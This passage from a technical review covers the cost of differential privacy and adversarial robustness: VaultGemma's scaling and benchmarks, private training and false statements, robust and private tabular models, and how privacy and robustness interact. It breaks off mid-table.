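These predictions are approximate. The configuration above makes about 240 passes over its records, while the experiments behind the scaling law made less than one pass over their data. McKenna and colleagues acknowledge that their results better represent a setting where each person keeps supplying new text. They also found that smaller batches sometimes gave a lower loss at the same moderate or high noise-batch ratio, and they couldn't fully explain why.

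Private training also makes it harder to tune large models with little compute. Developers often find a good learning rate on a small model and use a rule to convert it for a large one. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) show in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* that the usual rule fails with DP. The noise in a layer grows with the square root of its width, but the useful part of the gradient does not. A learning rate that keeps the total update at the right size therefore makes the useful part too small. They fix this by adjusting the small model's noise and clipping so that the ratio of noise to useful gradient is the same in both models.

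### VaultGemma

Google used a revised version of the scaling law to plan VaultGemma 1B, which it released in September 2025. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives these settings:

- a privacy budget of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens
- 100,000 steps, with an average batch of 517,989 sequences
- a noise multiplier of 0.614
- 2,048 of Google's TPU v6e chips

Google trained VaultGemma on the 13-trillion-token mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles it had used for Gemma 2 27B. At these settings, VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through the data. Google chose short sequences to save computation for larger batches. The final loss was within 1% of the scaling law's prediction.

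The table compares its benchmark scores with those of two ordinary models. The gap is VaultGemma's score minus that of Gemma 3 1B.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | −22.0 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 | −28.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | −19.6 |
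| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 | −11.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 | −9.4 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – | −3.1 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 | −6.7 |

Google's model card, *vaultgemma 1b*, lists the same scores for VaultGemma. It says the HellaSwag prompts included ten worked examples, while the technical report says they included none, so the HellaSwag comparison is slightly uncertain.

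The average gap is 14 points, but privacy may not explain all of it, because Gemma 3 is a newer generation with a different data mixture and training recipe. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, point out that no ordinary model matches VaultGemma exactly. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma but has about twice as many parameters.

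In Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) conclude that private training now produces models comparable to non-private models from "roughly five years ago". Their evidence is a comparison with GPT-2 1.5B, which dates from 2019, six years before VaultGemma. VaultGemma scores higher on three of the six tests the models share and lower on the other three.

Two of those results are weak evidence of the models' ability. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so both models do no better than always answering "yes". GPT-2's ARC-Challenge score also looks doubtful, because it is higher than Gemma 3's even though GPT-2 is 20 points behind on the easier questions. Without ARC-Challenge, VaultGemma averages 46.4 and GPT-2 averages 47.5. The claim is roughly right for models of this size, but not for the best models of the time. GPT-3, released in 2020, was more than a hundred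 times as large as GPT-2.

VaultGemma did better on a test of memorisation. The team gave it 50-token extracts from about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50 tokens. They found no exact copies and no copies with up to 10% of the text changed, while every ordinary Gemma model they tested reproduced some of its training text. This is good evidence against easy extraction, though other prompts might work better. The privacy guarantee is also weaker for repeated text, because the training mixture could include a document up to seven times and each copy counts as a separate record.

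VaultGemma still appears to be the largest open model pretrained entirely with DP. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) presents it as proof that DP works at production scale, and *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) uses it as its privately pretrained model.

### Private training and false statements

When a language model hasn't learned a fact, it often makes something up instead of leaving the fact out. In September 2026, Ramesh and colleagues reported that private training makes this more common.

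GPT-J 6B, an open model whose pretraining data ends in 2020, was fine-tuned to write a Wikipedia article when given its title. The training set had about 20,000 articles. It included 124 on AI topics, mostly products and models too recent to appear in GPT-J's pretraining data, and 231 newer articles on science.

They scored the generated articles with FactScore. It uses a language model to split a text into claims and check each against a reference, here the original Wikipedia article. The score is the percentage of claims that the reference supports.

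| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned, no privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

The falls of 2.5 to 6.1 points are large relative to the gain from ordinary fine-tuning, which was only 4 to 5 points. At ε = 16, the private model kept about a fifth of that gain on AI topics and just over a third on science topics. At ε = 8, its score on AI topics was slightly lower than before fine-tuning, though the difference could be due to chance. Scores on science topics fell less, probably because the older pretraining data already covered many of the same concepts.

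The evidence is weakest for AI topics at ε = 16, where the fall is statistically significant when the test counts every generated article separately, but not when it compares the worst article on each topic. On 250 older Wikipedia articles that GPT-J had probably seen in pretraining, private and ordinary fine-tuning gave almost the same scores. Private fine-tuning therefore seems to limit new learning without damaging what the model learned in pretraining.

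Five computer science graduate students also checked claims from articles on AI topics. Ramesh and colleagues chose 15 topics on which both the private model (ε = 16) and the ordinary one had a FactScore of at least 50, and 15 on which both scored lower. In the higher-scoring group, the students rated 51% of the ordinary model's claims as true, compared with 43% of the private model's. The source article supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. In the lower-scoring group, the two models had about the same share of true claims, but the share supported by the source article was 19% for the ordinary model and 9% for the private one.

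FactScore may underestimate the harm from private training. The students mostly agreed with one another but agreed much less with the automated judge, especially on text from the private model.

Some of the false claims recurred across several generated articles. When asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, the private models repeatedly described a video game, including its enemies and an invented development company. The non-private model correctly called it a model but was wrong about its use.

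Ramesh and colleagues partly attribute the errors to flatter predictions. After private fine-tuning, the model spread its probability over more possible next tokens. Its most likely tokens remained fairly similar to the ordinary model's on familiar articles but overlapped less on new ones. More of the probability could therefore go to wrong answers on new articles. This fits the pattern in the scores but doesn't prove that flatter predictions caused the errors.

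VaultGemma also produced fewer supported claims than ordinary Gemma models when given the same kinds of titles:

| Topics | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Older Wikipedia articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

On science, VaultGemma only matched GPT-2, whose training data predates these articles and excludes Wikipedia. It did much better than GPT-2 on AI topics, but most of those didn't exist in 2019, when GPT-2 was released. The gap of 6 to 11 points between VaultGemma and Gemma 2 2B helps estimate the loss from private training because the two had the same data mixture, although Gemma 2's larger size probably explains part of the gap.

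### How often must a fact recur?

Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. The number of sequences needed depends on the training setup.

Ramesh and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 and made-up facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times in every pass through the data, and training lasted 15 passes. The pretrained model needed:

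- one appearance per pass without privacy
- either 7 or 30 at ε = 1,311 (the paper gives both figures)
- 60 at ε = 30

At ε = 13 and below, the model learned none of the facts, even those it had seen 900 times in total. A version that started from random weights needed to see a fact 30 times per pass to learn it at ε = 1,311, and it learned none under stricter budgets.

These thresholds don't carry over directly to larger training runs. With more records and larger batches, a developer can use a lower ratio of noise to batch size at the same ε, so a model might learn rarer facts. But Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the number of records needed to learn a fact can still be high with 200,000 records in total. On news questions, models trained on private synthetic text began to beat the untrained model only when about 600 records supported the answer.

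### Why perplexity missed the loss

Articles generated by the private GPT-J model at ε = 16 often had lower perplexity than those from the ordinary model, even though fewer of their claims were correct. Low perplexity means only that the text is predictable, and a fluent sentence about a non-existent video game can be very predictable.

Measuring perplexity on real articles doesn't solve the problem, because perplexity averages over every token and only a few tokens carry the facts. Suppose a 50-token passage contains one name. An ordinary model gives the correct name a probability of 50%, while a private model gives it 1%. This raises the private model's log loss on that token by 3.9, but its average over the passage by only 0.08. If the private model is slightly better at predicting the other 49 tokens, giving them probabilities of 54% instead of 50%, the two models have about the same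 perplexity even though the private one has barely learned the name.

Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles the original. For Gemma 3 4B on the Geminon data, the score fell only from 0.83 without privacy to 0.73 at ε = 10, while accuracy on factual questions fell from 92.5% to 3.9%. The private text kept much of the original's style and structure but few of its facts.

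The measured loss also depends on the test text. *LLM-CEG* (2026) fine-tuned models on clinical text, then tested them on 50 general sentences with no medical content. The ordinary model had a perplexity of 180, compared with 120 to 122 for private models at ε = 8, 2 and 0.5. The ordinary model had overfitted to the clinical text, so the lower perplexity shows that private training better preserved general language ability. It does not show that the private models learned more about medicine.

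Loss on suitable test text is a reasonable measure of how well a language model predicts that kind of text. But *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) goes too far in calling loss "an effective universal proxy" for a model's usefulness, as the GPT-J and Geminon results show, at least when training is meant to teach the model facts.

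## What do robustness and privacy cost on tabular data?

Adversarial training often lowers a tabular model's accuracy only slightly. Across four datasets, it reduced AUC by less than one point for three of five neural-network designs, but by up to 6.6 points for the other two.

How much privacy reduces a model's performance depends heavily on the number of rows in the table. One private model's AUC was about 13 points lower at ε ≈ 0.3 than at ε ≈ 8 on tables with fewer than 2,000 rows, but about one point lower on tables with 10,000 rows or more.

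### How tables differ from images and text

Tabular datasets are often small. The 33 tables used for the main privacy results below have between 748 and 78,053 rows, while ImageNet has 1.3 million training images. Tabular data also mixes categories with numbers on unrelated scales, so it has no natural equivalent of shifting every colour value in an image by 8/255.

An attacker also has less freedom. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, set out four kinds of rule that an altered row must obey:

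- **Fixed columns.** A loan applicant can't change the 19 columns that the lender controls.
- **Limits.** In the credit data, each value must stay within the range found in the training rows.
- **Types.** A whole number must stay whole, and a category must remain one of the available options.
- **Relationships.** The hostname in a web address can't be longer than the whole address.

The attacker therefore looks for an alteration v of size at most r such that x + v also obeys every rule. If the altered row breaks a rule, the system can reject it and the attack fails.

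Ordinary PGD ignores such rules, so Simonetto and colleagues built an attack called CAA from two methods. One follows the gradient as PGD does, but it subtracts a penalty from the loss for each broken rule:

loss to maximize = L(θ, x + v, y) − Σ penalty for each broken rule

One attack method recalculates, after every step, any column that must equal a formula of the others. The other is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered rows and breeds new ones from those that best fool the model, stay close to the original data and obey its rules.

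Weaker attacks can make a model look far more robust than it is. On a phishing dataset, the TabTransformer network detected 91.9% of phishing addresses under an earlier gradient attack, 10.9% under the new gradient method and 8.9% under the full attack. On botnet traffic, the TabNet network detected 96.1% of malicious connections under the gradient method and none under the full attack.

### Robust neural networks on five datasets

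Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, used CAA to compare more than 200 models, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. They chose datasets from areas where someone might have a reason to attack:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Rows | Columns | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (LCLD) | Whether a borrower will fail to repay | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 |
| Botnet (CTU) | Whether traffic comes from hijacked computers | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
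| Intensive care (WiDS) | Whether a patient will die | 91,713 | 186 | 31 |
| Malware | Whether a program is malicious | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 |
| Phishing (URL) | Whether a web address is fraudulent | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |

The study trained five kinds of neural network with and without adversarial training. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, as language models do. RLN adjusts how strongly training shrinks each weight, STG learns which columns to ignore, and VIME learns partly from rows without labels.

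In the headline credit results, "accuracy" is the share of bad loans that the model detects, usually called recall. It covers only one class because Simonetto and colleagues attack only the rows that an attacker would want to disguise, which here are the loans that borrowers fail to repay. Adversarial training raised TabTransformer's recall on clean data from 69.5% to 73.9% but lowered STG's from 66.4% to 15.6%. Neither change shows how accuracy across both classes changed.

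Their detailed results also include accuracy on all loans and AUC. This table shows each measure before and after adversarial training, as percentages:

| Network | Bad loans detected | Bad loans detected under attack | Accuracy on all loans | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 → 73.9 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 63.3 → 59.0 | 71.7 → 71.1 |
| RLN | 68.3 → 69.5 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 64.1 → 62.8 | 71.9 → 71.6 |
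| VIME | 67.0 → 65.5 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 64.5 → 65.1 | 71.4 → 71.3 |
| STG | 66.4 → 15.6 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 64.6 → 78.8 | 70.9 → 67.9 |
| TabNet | 67.4 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 65.6 → 79.9 | 72.2 → 65.6 |

Adversarial training changed how many loans the networks flagged as bad. Calculated from the published precision and recall, the share that TabTransformer flagged rose from about 45% to 51%, so it caught more bad loans but also wrongly flagged more good ones. The share that STG flagged fell from 42% to 8%. STG's accuracy rose because only a fifth of the loans are bad, and a model that approves every application, as TabNet did after adversarial training, is right 79.9% of the time.

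AUC is a fairer measure of the drop in performance because it doesn't depend on the developer's threshold for flagging a loan. TabTransformer's AUC fell by 0.6 points and STG's by 3.0.

TabTransformer's gain in robustness is much too large to come from the shift in its threshold. Under attack, it still detected 95% of the bad loans it caught without the attack. One possible reason robustness reduces accuracy so little is that a robust model can rely on the columns an applicant can't change. Those columns would play the same part as the strong feature in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task.

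The next table gives AUC and recall under attack for three of the other datasets, again before and after adversarial training:

| Network | Phishing: AUC | Phishing: under attack | Intensive care: AUC | Intensive care: under attack | Botnet: AUC | Botnet: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 98.1 → 97.4 | 8.9 → 56.7 | 87.4 → 86.9 | 45.9 → 65.1 | 97.9 → 98.5 | 95.3 → 95.3 |
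| RLN | 98.4 → 97.7 | 10.8 → 56.2 | 86.9 → 86.7 | 60.9 → 66.6 | 99.1 → 99.0 | 94.1 → 97.1 |
| VIME | 97.4 → 97.3 | 49.5 → 69.8 | 86.5 → 85.8 | 50.3 → 52.1 | 98.7 → 98.3 | 40.8 → 94.0 |
| STG | 97.3 → 94.9 | 58.0 → 90.0 | 86.6 → 86.5 | 50.3 → 45.2 | 98.8 → 98.6 | 95.3 → 95.1 |
| TabNet | 98.6 → 94.7 | 11.0 → 91.8 | 87.0 → 83.5 | 5.3 → 58.4 | 99.6 → 97.8 | 0.0 → 0.2 |

Across these three datasets and credit, adversarial training lowers clean AUC by an average of 1.3 points, or 0.6 without TabNet. Before adversarial training, TabNet had the highest AUC of the five networks on three of the four datasets, and it lost the most on all four. Each clean score seems to come from a single trained model, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

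TabNet's 91.8% on phishing is also less impressive than it looks, because after adversarial training the model labels about 79% of all addresses as fraudulent, although only half of them are. A model that flags everything has perfect recall, with or without an attack. One VIME model in the benchmark does this with botnet traffic, scoring 100% on both clean and attacked inputs while misclassifying 99.3% of all connections.

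On the malware dataset, all five networks kept a recall of at least 93% under attack without adversarial training. This may be because valid alterations are hard to find across 24,222 columns, so a better attack might still succeed.

### Adding synthetic rows

Simonetto and colleagues also trained the networks on extra rows from several generators, including TVAE, a neural network that learns to imitate the training data. On the credit dataset, VIME with adversarial training alone detected 10.4% of bad loans under attack. Adding TVAE's rows raised this to 66.1% and lowered VIME's AUC only from 71.3 to 70.5.

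This resembles the gains from synthetic images on CIFAR-10, but a shortage of data is a less convincing explanation here because the credit dataset already had 915,000 real training rows. The generated rows may have helped by adding unusual combinations of values, but the benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

Under adversarial training, Cutmix was the best generator most often, in 7 of 20 combinations of network and dataset. It is also the simplest, building a new row by taking half its values from one real row and half from another of the same class.

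The benchmark paper reports that clean and robust performance become correlated once developers use both adversarial training and synthetic rows. On the credit dataset, the correlation rises from 0.15 to 0.76. Much of this probably comes from using recall as the measure. When few attacks succeed, recall under attack nearly equals ordinary recall, and both rise or fall with the decision threshold. With adversarial training, three STG models on the credit dataset detect 82.0%, 69.4% and 37.6% of bad loans normally, and 81.2%, 68.2% and 36.2% under attack, even though their AUCs are all close to 70.

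### The comparison with trees

Neural networks are often not the best ordinary models for tables. XGBoost, a widely used program, combines many decision trees, each of which sorts rows by a series of simple questions such as whether income is above a threshold. In the same benchmark, it had the highest AUC on four of the five datasets:

| Dataset | XGBoost | Best ordinary neural network | RLN after adversarial training |
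|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 72.3 | 72.2 | 71.6 |
| Botnet | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| Intensive care | 88.7 | 87.4 | 86.7 |
| Malware | 99.7 | 99.4 | – |
| Phishing | 99.3 | 98.6 | 97.7 |

A developer who replaces XGBoost with a robust RLN loses 0.4 to 2.0 points. Adversarial training accounts for only 0.1 to 0.7 of those points, and the rest comes from using an RLN instead of XGBoost. As with images, a protected model can trail the best available model by several times as much as it trails its own unprotected version.

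Simonetto and colleagues didn't attack XGBoost, so their results don't show how much robustness the developer would gain from the switch. Gradient attacks don't work directly on trees because a tree's output stays constant until an input value crosses a threshold, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. A genetic algorithm doesn't need a gradient, so it can attack both trees and neural networks.

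Trees can also be trained for robustness by changing how they choose thresholds. Ordinary training picks the threshold that best separates the classes, while robust training makes this choice assuming that an attacker can move any row within r of the threshold to the wrong side.

Suppose one threshold sorts 95% of rows correctly, but 30% of all rows are correctly sorted and within r of it. Its accuracy under attack is then 65%. A second threshold sorts 88% correctly, with only 3% of rows at risk, so its accuracy under attack is 85%. Robust training selects the second, which lowers clean accuracy by seven points. The loss is small when few rows lie near the threshold with the best clean accuracy, or when an attacker can't change the column.

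### Private prediction from a table

Privacy matters particularly for tables because a row often describes one person. The newest tabular models also give attackers an unusually direct route to the data. TabPFN and TabICL are transformers pretrained on simulated tables. A hospital using one supplies its labelled rows as context, and the model predicts labels for new rows without further training, so the patients' records, or representations of them, must stay available whenever the model makes a prediction.

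In *TabPATE*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) ran membership inference attacks on this kind of model with five small datasets. An attacker who saw the predicted probabilities identified 9.9% of the rows in the context while wrongly flagging 1% of other rows. An attacker who could also plant misleading rows in the context identified 75.4%.

Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, designed a private model of the same type, called PrivTab. It reads the sensitive table once and produces a noisy summary, then makes every prediction from the summary alone. It builds the summary in these steps:

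1. Convert each row, including its label, into a list of 256 numbers without looking at any other row.
2. For each of 128 summary vectors, add up contributions from all the rows. Each contribution has length 1 at most.
3. Add Gaussian noise to every number in the summary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice more, using the noisy summary to decide what to look for in the rows.

Replacing one row changes each summary vector by at most 2, so it changes all 128 together by at most 2√128 ≈ 22.6. This limit and the noise that the guarantee requires don't depend on the number of rows, so a larger table can produce a much clearer summary.

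The developers pretrained PrivTab on simulated tables with the noise already added, so it would learn to predict from noisy summaries. Since the simulated tables contain no real person's data, Tramèr and colleagues' objection to pretraining on web data doesn't apply.

### What μ means

Alrawajfeh and colleagues express the privacy guarantee as a single number, μ. It means that detecting whether a record has been replaced is at least as hard as telling whether a single number was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. A smaller μ means stronger privacy.

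A value of μ corresponds to many pairs of ε and δ, related by

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε × Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

At μ = 0.4, setting δ = 10⁻⁵ gives ε ≈ 1.6, and an attacker who starts with even odds can guess correctly at most Φ(μ/2) = 58% of the time. At μ = 1.6, ε is about 7.6 and the limit is 79%. A guarantee of ε = 7.6 alone would allow an accuracy of 99.95%, so μ is a more informative measure of the protection.

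These guarantees cover replacing one row with another. That is stricter than covering the addition or removal of a row, so the ε values aren't directly comparable with those of many image and language models.

### Private models on 33 tables

Alrawajfeh and colleagues compared PrivTab with logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units, both trained with a variant of DP-SGD. They used 33 classification datasets from TabArena, a public benchmark, and averaged results over ten random train-test splits of each. The table shows the average difference in AUC, in points, from logistic regression trained without privacy. The ε values assume δ = 10⁻⁵.

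| μ | ε | PrivTab | Private neural network | Private logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.16 | −12.2 | −19.2 | −12.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | −7.7 | −14.8 | −9.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | −4.7 | −9.5 | −6.6 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | −2.6 | −5.1 | −4.7 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | −1.5 | −1.7 | −3.4 |
| 1.6 | 7.6 | −0.9 | +0.1 | −2.4 |

PrivTab has the smallest gap at every privacy level except the weakest, where the neural network does better. At μ = 0.05, PrivTab's lead over private logistic regression is too small to be meaningful. Its pretraining covered values of μ from 0.16 to 64, so the two strictest tests fall outside that range.

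Ordinary logistic regression is an easy reference to match. It predicts from a weighted sum of the columns, so it can't learn that two columns matter only in combination unless someone adds a column for that combination. At μ = 1.6, the private neural network beats private logistic regression by about 2.5 points, which suggests that many of these tables contain patterns that a weighted sum misses. The neural network's gap of +0.1 therefore shows only that it roughly matches a simple ordinary model. The gap would probably be larger against a good ordinary neural network or XGBoost. The comparison also leaves out privately trained trees, although trees are among the strongest ordinary models.

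The measured loss from privacy also depends on the metric. At μ = 1.6, private logistic regression is only 2.4 AUC points behind the non-private version, but its log loss is about twice as high on average. This means it still ranks most cases correctly but gives them poor probabilities, which would matter a great deal to an insurer setting prices and little to a charity choosing whom to call first.

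At μ = 0.4, PrivTab's average log loss is 28% higher than that of ordinary logistic regression. The increase is 38% for the private neural network and 151% for private logistic regression. PrivTab probably does well because its pretraining penalised overconfident predictions from noisy summaries. The increases vary a lot between datasets, and the 95% interval for PrivTab's runs from 9% to 54%.

PrivTab also takes far less GPU time to fit. Preparing it for all 33 datasets, six privacy levels and ten splits took 30 seconds, compared with about 130 hours for the neural network and 400 for logistic regression. The 30 seconds exclude pretraining, which PrivTab's developers had to do only once. Tuning the learning rate of the two baselines for each dataset and privacy level used up part of their privacy budget as well as time. PrivTab is slower at making predictions, but a laptop still processed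 a typical set of test rows in only 67 milliseconds.

### How the loss depends on the number of rows

The averages over 33 datasets hide a large difference between small and large ones. The next table groups the published results by dataset size and shows how many points of AUC each model loses compared with the same model at μ = 1.6. These losses don't depend on the choice of reference model, but they also exclude any loss that remains at μ = 1.6.

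| Rows | Datasets | PrivTab, μ = 0.4 | PrivTab, μ = 0.1 | PrivTab, μ = 0.05 | Private logistic regression, μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 10 | 3.5 | 12.6 | 20.9 | 10.4 |
| 2,000 to 9,999 | 11 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 12.8 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 or more | 12 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

On a diabetes dataset with 768 rows, PrivTab's AUC falls from 82.8 at μ = 1.6 to 57.4 at μ = 0.05, not far above guessing. On a bank marketing dataset with 45,211 rows, it falls only from 73.0 to 71.5.

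The size of the noise explains this pattern. At μ = 0.4, PrivTab adds noise with a standard deviation of about 98 to each number in the summary. If 100 rows push a summary vector in the same direction, their total contribution is at most 100, about the same as the noise in that direction. With 10,000 such rows, the total could be a hundred times the noise. This agrees with the theoretical results of Bassily and colleagues, in which the loss from privacy shrinks as the number of records grows.

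Simpler models can also do better on small tables when privacy is strict. At μ = 0.05, private logistic regression has a higher AUC than PrivTab on eight of the ten smallest datasets. On one with 748 blood donors, the AUC is 66.7 for logistic regression and 53.2 for PrivTab.

A model whose score drops little under differential privacy isn't always the best choice, as with the fixed image encoders on chest X-rays. On a table of 78,053 astronomical objects, PrivTab scores about 95 at every privacy level, while private logistic regression scores between 97.5 and 98.6. Alrawajfeh and colleagues acknowledge that PrivTab may stop improving as tables grow, while models trained on each dataset can keep improving.

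### Preparing the columns privately

Before training, developers usually rescale each column using its mean and standard deviation, which reveals information because both depend on the private rows. Alrawajfeh and colleagues used the exact means and standard deviations for all the models in the benchmark, so the stated privacy guarantees don't cover this step.

They tested a fully private version on five datasets at a total of μ = 0.4. Privacy losses in this system combine like the sides of a right triangle, so they could spend 0.24 on rescaling and 0.32 on prediction:

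√(0.24² + 0.32²) = 0.4

To limit any one row's effect on the mean, a developer must set a lower and upper limit for each column. Taking these limits from the data would also leak information, so the researchers gave a language model the public descriptions of the columns and asked it for plausible limits. On four of the five datasets, PrivTab did about as well with these limits as with the true ones.

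This works less well for tables with many columns. In this experiment, values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the noise in each column's total has a standard deviation of √d/0.12, where d is the number of columns. The diabetes dataset has 8 columns and about 614 training rows, so the error in each mean is around 4% of the column's range. With 100 columns and the same number of rows, it would be around 14%.

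PrivTab's privacy unit is a single row, so someone with several rows has weaker protection than the stated μ.

### Private labels and synthetic tables

A private system can also release a new table that is safe to use with an ordinary model. Programs such as AIM and MST do this by measuring noisy statistics for small groups of columns, then generating rows that match those statistics. They have to reproduce the relationships between all the columns, and the privacy budget has to cover every measurement.

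TabPATE, the method from Wahdany and colleagues, spends the budget mainly on labels:

1. Divide the private rows into separate groups, and give each group to its own copy of TabPFN as context. These copies are the "teachers".
2. Make up new rows by picking random values within each column's known range.
3. Ask every teacher to label each made-up row, and add noise to the vote counts.
4. If the teachers mostly agree, keep the row with the winning label. Otherwise, discard it.
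5. Use the labelled made-up rows as the context for a final copy of TabPFN.

Each private row trains only one teacher, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 100 teachers vote 80 to 20, and the noise added to each count has a standard deviation of 10. The noise will almost never change the winner, but if the vote is 55 to 45, it will do so about a quarter of the time. Using more teachers makes the vote less sensitive to noise but leaves each teacher fewer rows to learn from, which is a particular problem for small tables.

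The tests used five datasets of 748 to 5,404 rows each. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on each class, so guessing scores 50%.

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN without privacy | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| TabPATE | 55.6% | 71.2% |
| PromptPATE (teachers label real public rows) | 61.3% | 68.6% |
| Noisy vote for every prediction | 52.6% | 61.3% |
| Synthetic table from AIM or MST | 51.9% | 52.3% |
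| Neural network with DP-SGD | 51.9% | 52.3% |

TabPATE keeps about 79% of TabPFN's advantage over guessing at ε = 10, but only 21% at ε = 1. PromptPATE does better at ε = 1 because its teachers label real rows from the same source as the private data, but a hospital would rarely have such rows free of privacy restrictions.

The last two rows of the table aren't reliable evidence against synthetic data or DP-SGD. Both methods have exactly the same averages and spread at both budgets, and so does DP-TabICL, a third method the paper tested. Three such different methods are very unlikely to produce identical results, so the table may contain an error.

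The scores also look low beside those of Alrawajfeh and colleagues. On the three of the five datasets that both studies used, their private logistic regression had AUCs of 71.0, 73.5 and 83.6 at ε ≈ 7.6, far better than guessing. AUC and balanced accuracy can differ when a model's threshold is poorly chosen, but scores so close to 50% at ε = 10 suggest a problem with the baselines.

Wahdany and colleagues also tried predicting numbers, such as house prices, where privacy reduced accuracy more. They divided the typical error by the standard deviation of the true values, so always predicting the average scores about 1 and a perfect model scores 0. Over eight datasets, the mean error was 0.41 without privacy and 0.81 with TabPATE at ε = 10. Using part of the privacy budget for noisy statistics, which made the made-up rows more like real ones, reduced TabPATE's error to 0.76.

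The effect of differential privacy on error varied widely. The error rose from 0.36 to 0.60 on Californian house prices and from 0.24 to 0.95 on house prices from Ames, Iowa, where the private model did little better than predicting the average price for every house.

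## What happens when a model must be both robust and private?

A model trained for both robustness and privacy usually loses more accuracy than one trained for either alone. In *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) tested small networks on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 66.0% after adversarial training, 54.6% after DP-SGD and 43.1% after both together. Adding DP-SGD to adversarial training also lowered robust accuracy from 33.7% to 24.4%.

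It is less clear whether training for only one of these properties weakens the other. DP-SGD makes some networks easier to fool with adversarial examples, but how much depends heavily on settings that don't change the privacy guarantee. Adversarial training can make membership inference easier, mainly when the network overfits.

### Does private training weaken robustness?

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) reported that DP-SGD can make networks more vulnerable to altered images, although some of their private networks seemed more robust than ordinary ones. In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) tested more kinds of attack on MNIST and concluded that the apparent gains in robustness were probably not real.

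They trained two small networks with various noise multipliers and clipping norms, then attacked 1,000 images that each network had classified correctly. Lower clean accuracy therefore can't explain the results. One of the attacks, the Boundary Attack, doesn't use gradients. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original, keeping the prediction wrong. The table shows how often it succeeded with an ℓ2 change of at most 1:

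| Training | Custom network | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.1% | 27.5% |
| DP-SGD, σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 21.6% | 38.5% |
| DP-SGD, σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 86.9% | 57.2% |
| DP-SGD, σ = 3, C = 10 | 93.6% | 91.5% |

The custom networks that the Boundary Attack fooled most easily, those with C = 10 and σ of 2 or 3, looked robust under PGD. PGD's success rate against them stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%.

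The reason is gradient masking. Many gradients in these private networks were exactly zero and others were extremely large, so they gave PGD little useful guidance toward the misclassified images that lay close by.

The results were milder with C = 1. A Boundary Attack allowed a change of size 2 fooled the custom network 70.9% of the time after training with σ = 1.3, compared with 83.2% after ordinary training. The clipping norm C doesn't affect ε, but Boenisch and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.05 throughout, so raising C from 1 to 10 added ten times as much noise to every update. Their most fragile networks may therefore have been poorly tuned.

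### The effect of the learning rate

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that tuning explains much of the earlier evidence. They trained a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 on features from SimCLRv2, a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images. None of the models below had adversarial training. The private models all have the same guarantee, ε = 2, because the learning rate does not affect the privacy accounting.

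| Training | Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD, 2/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 1/64 | 89.5% | 81.0% |
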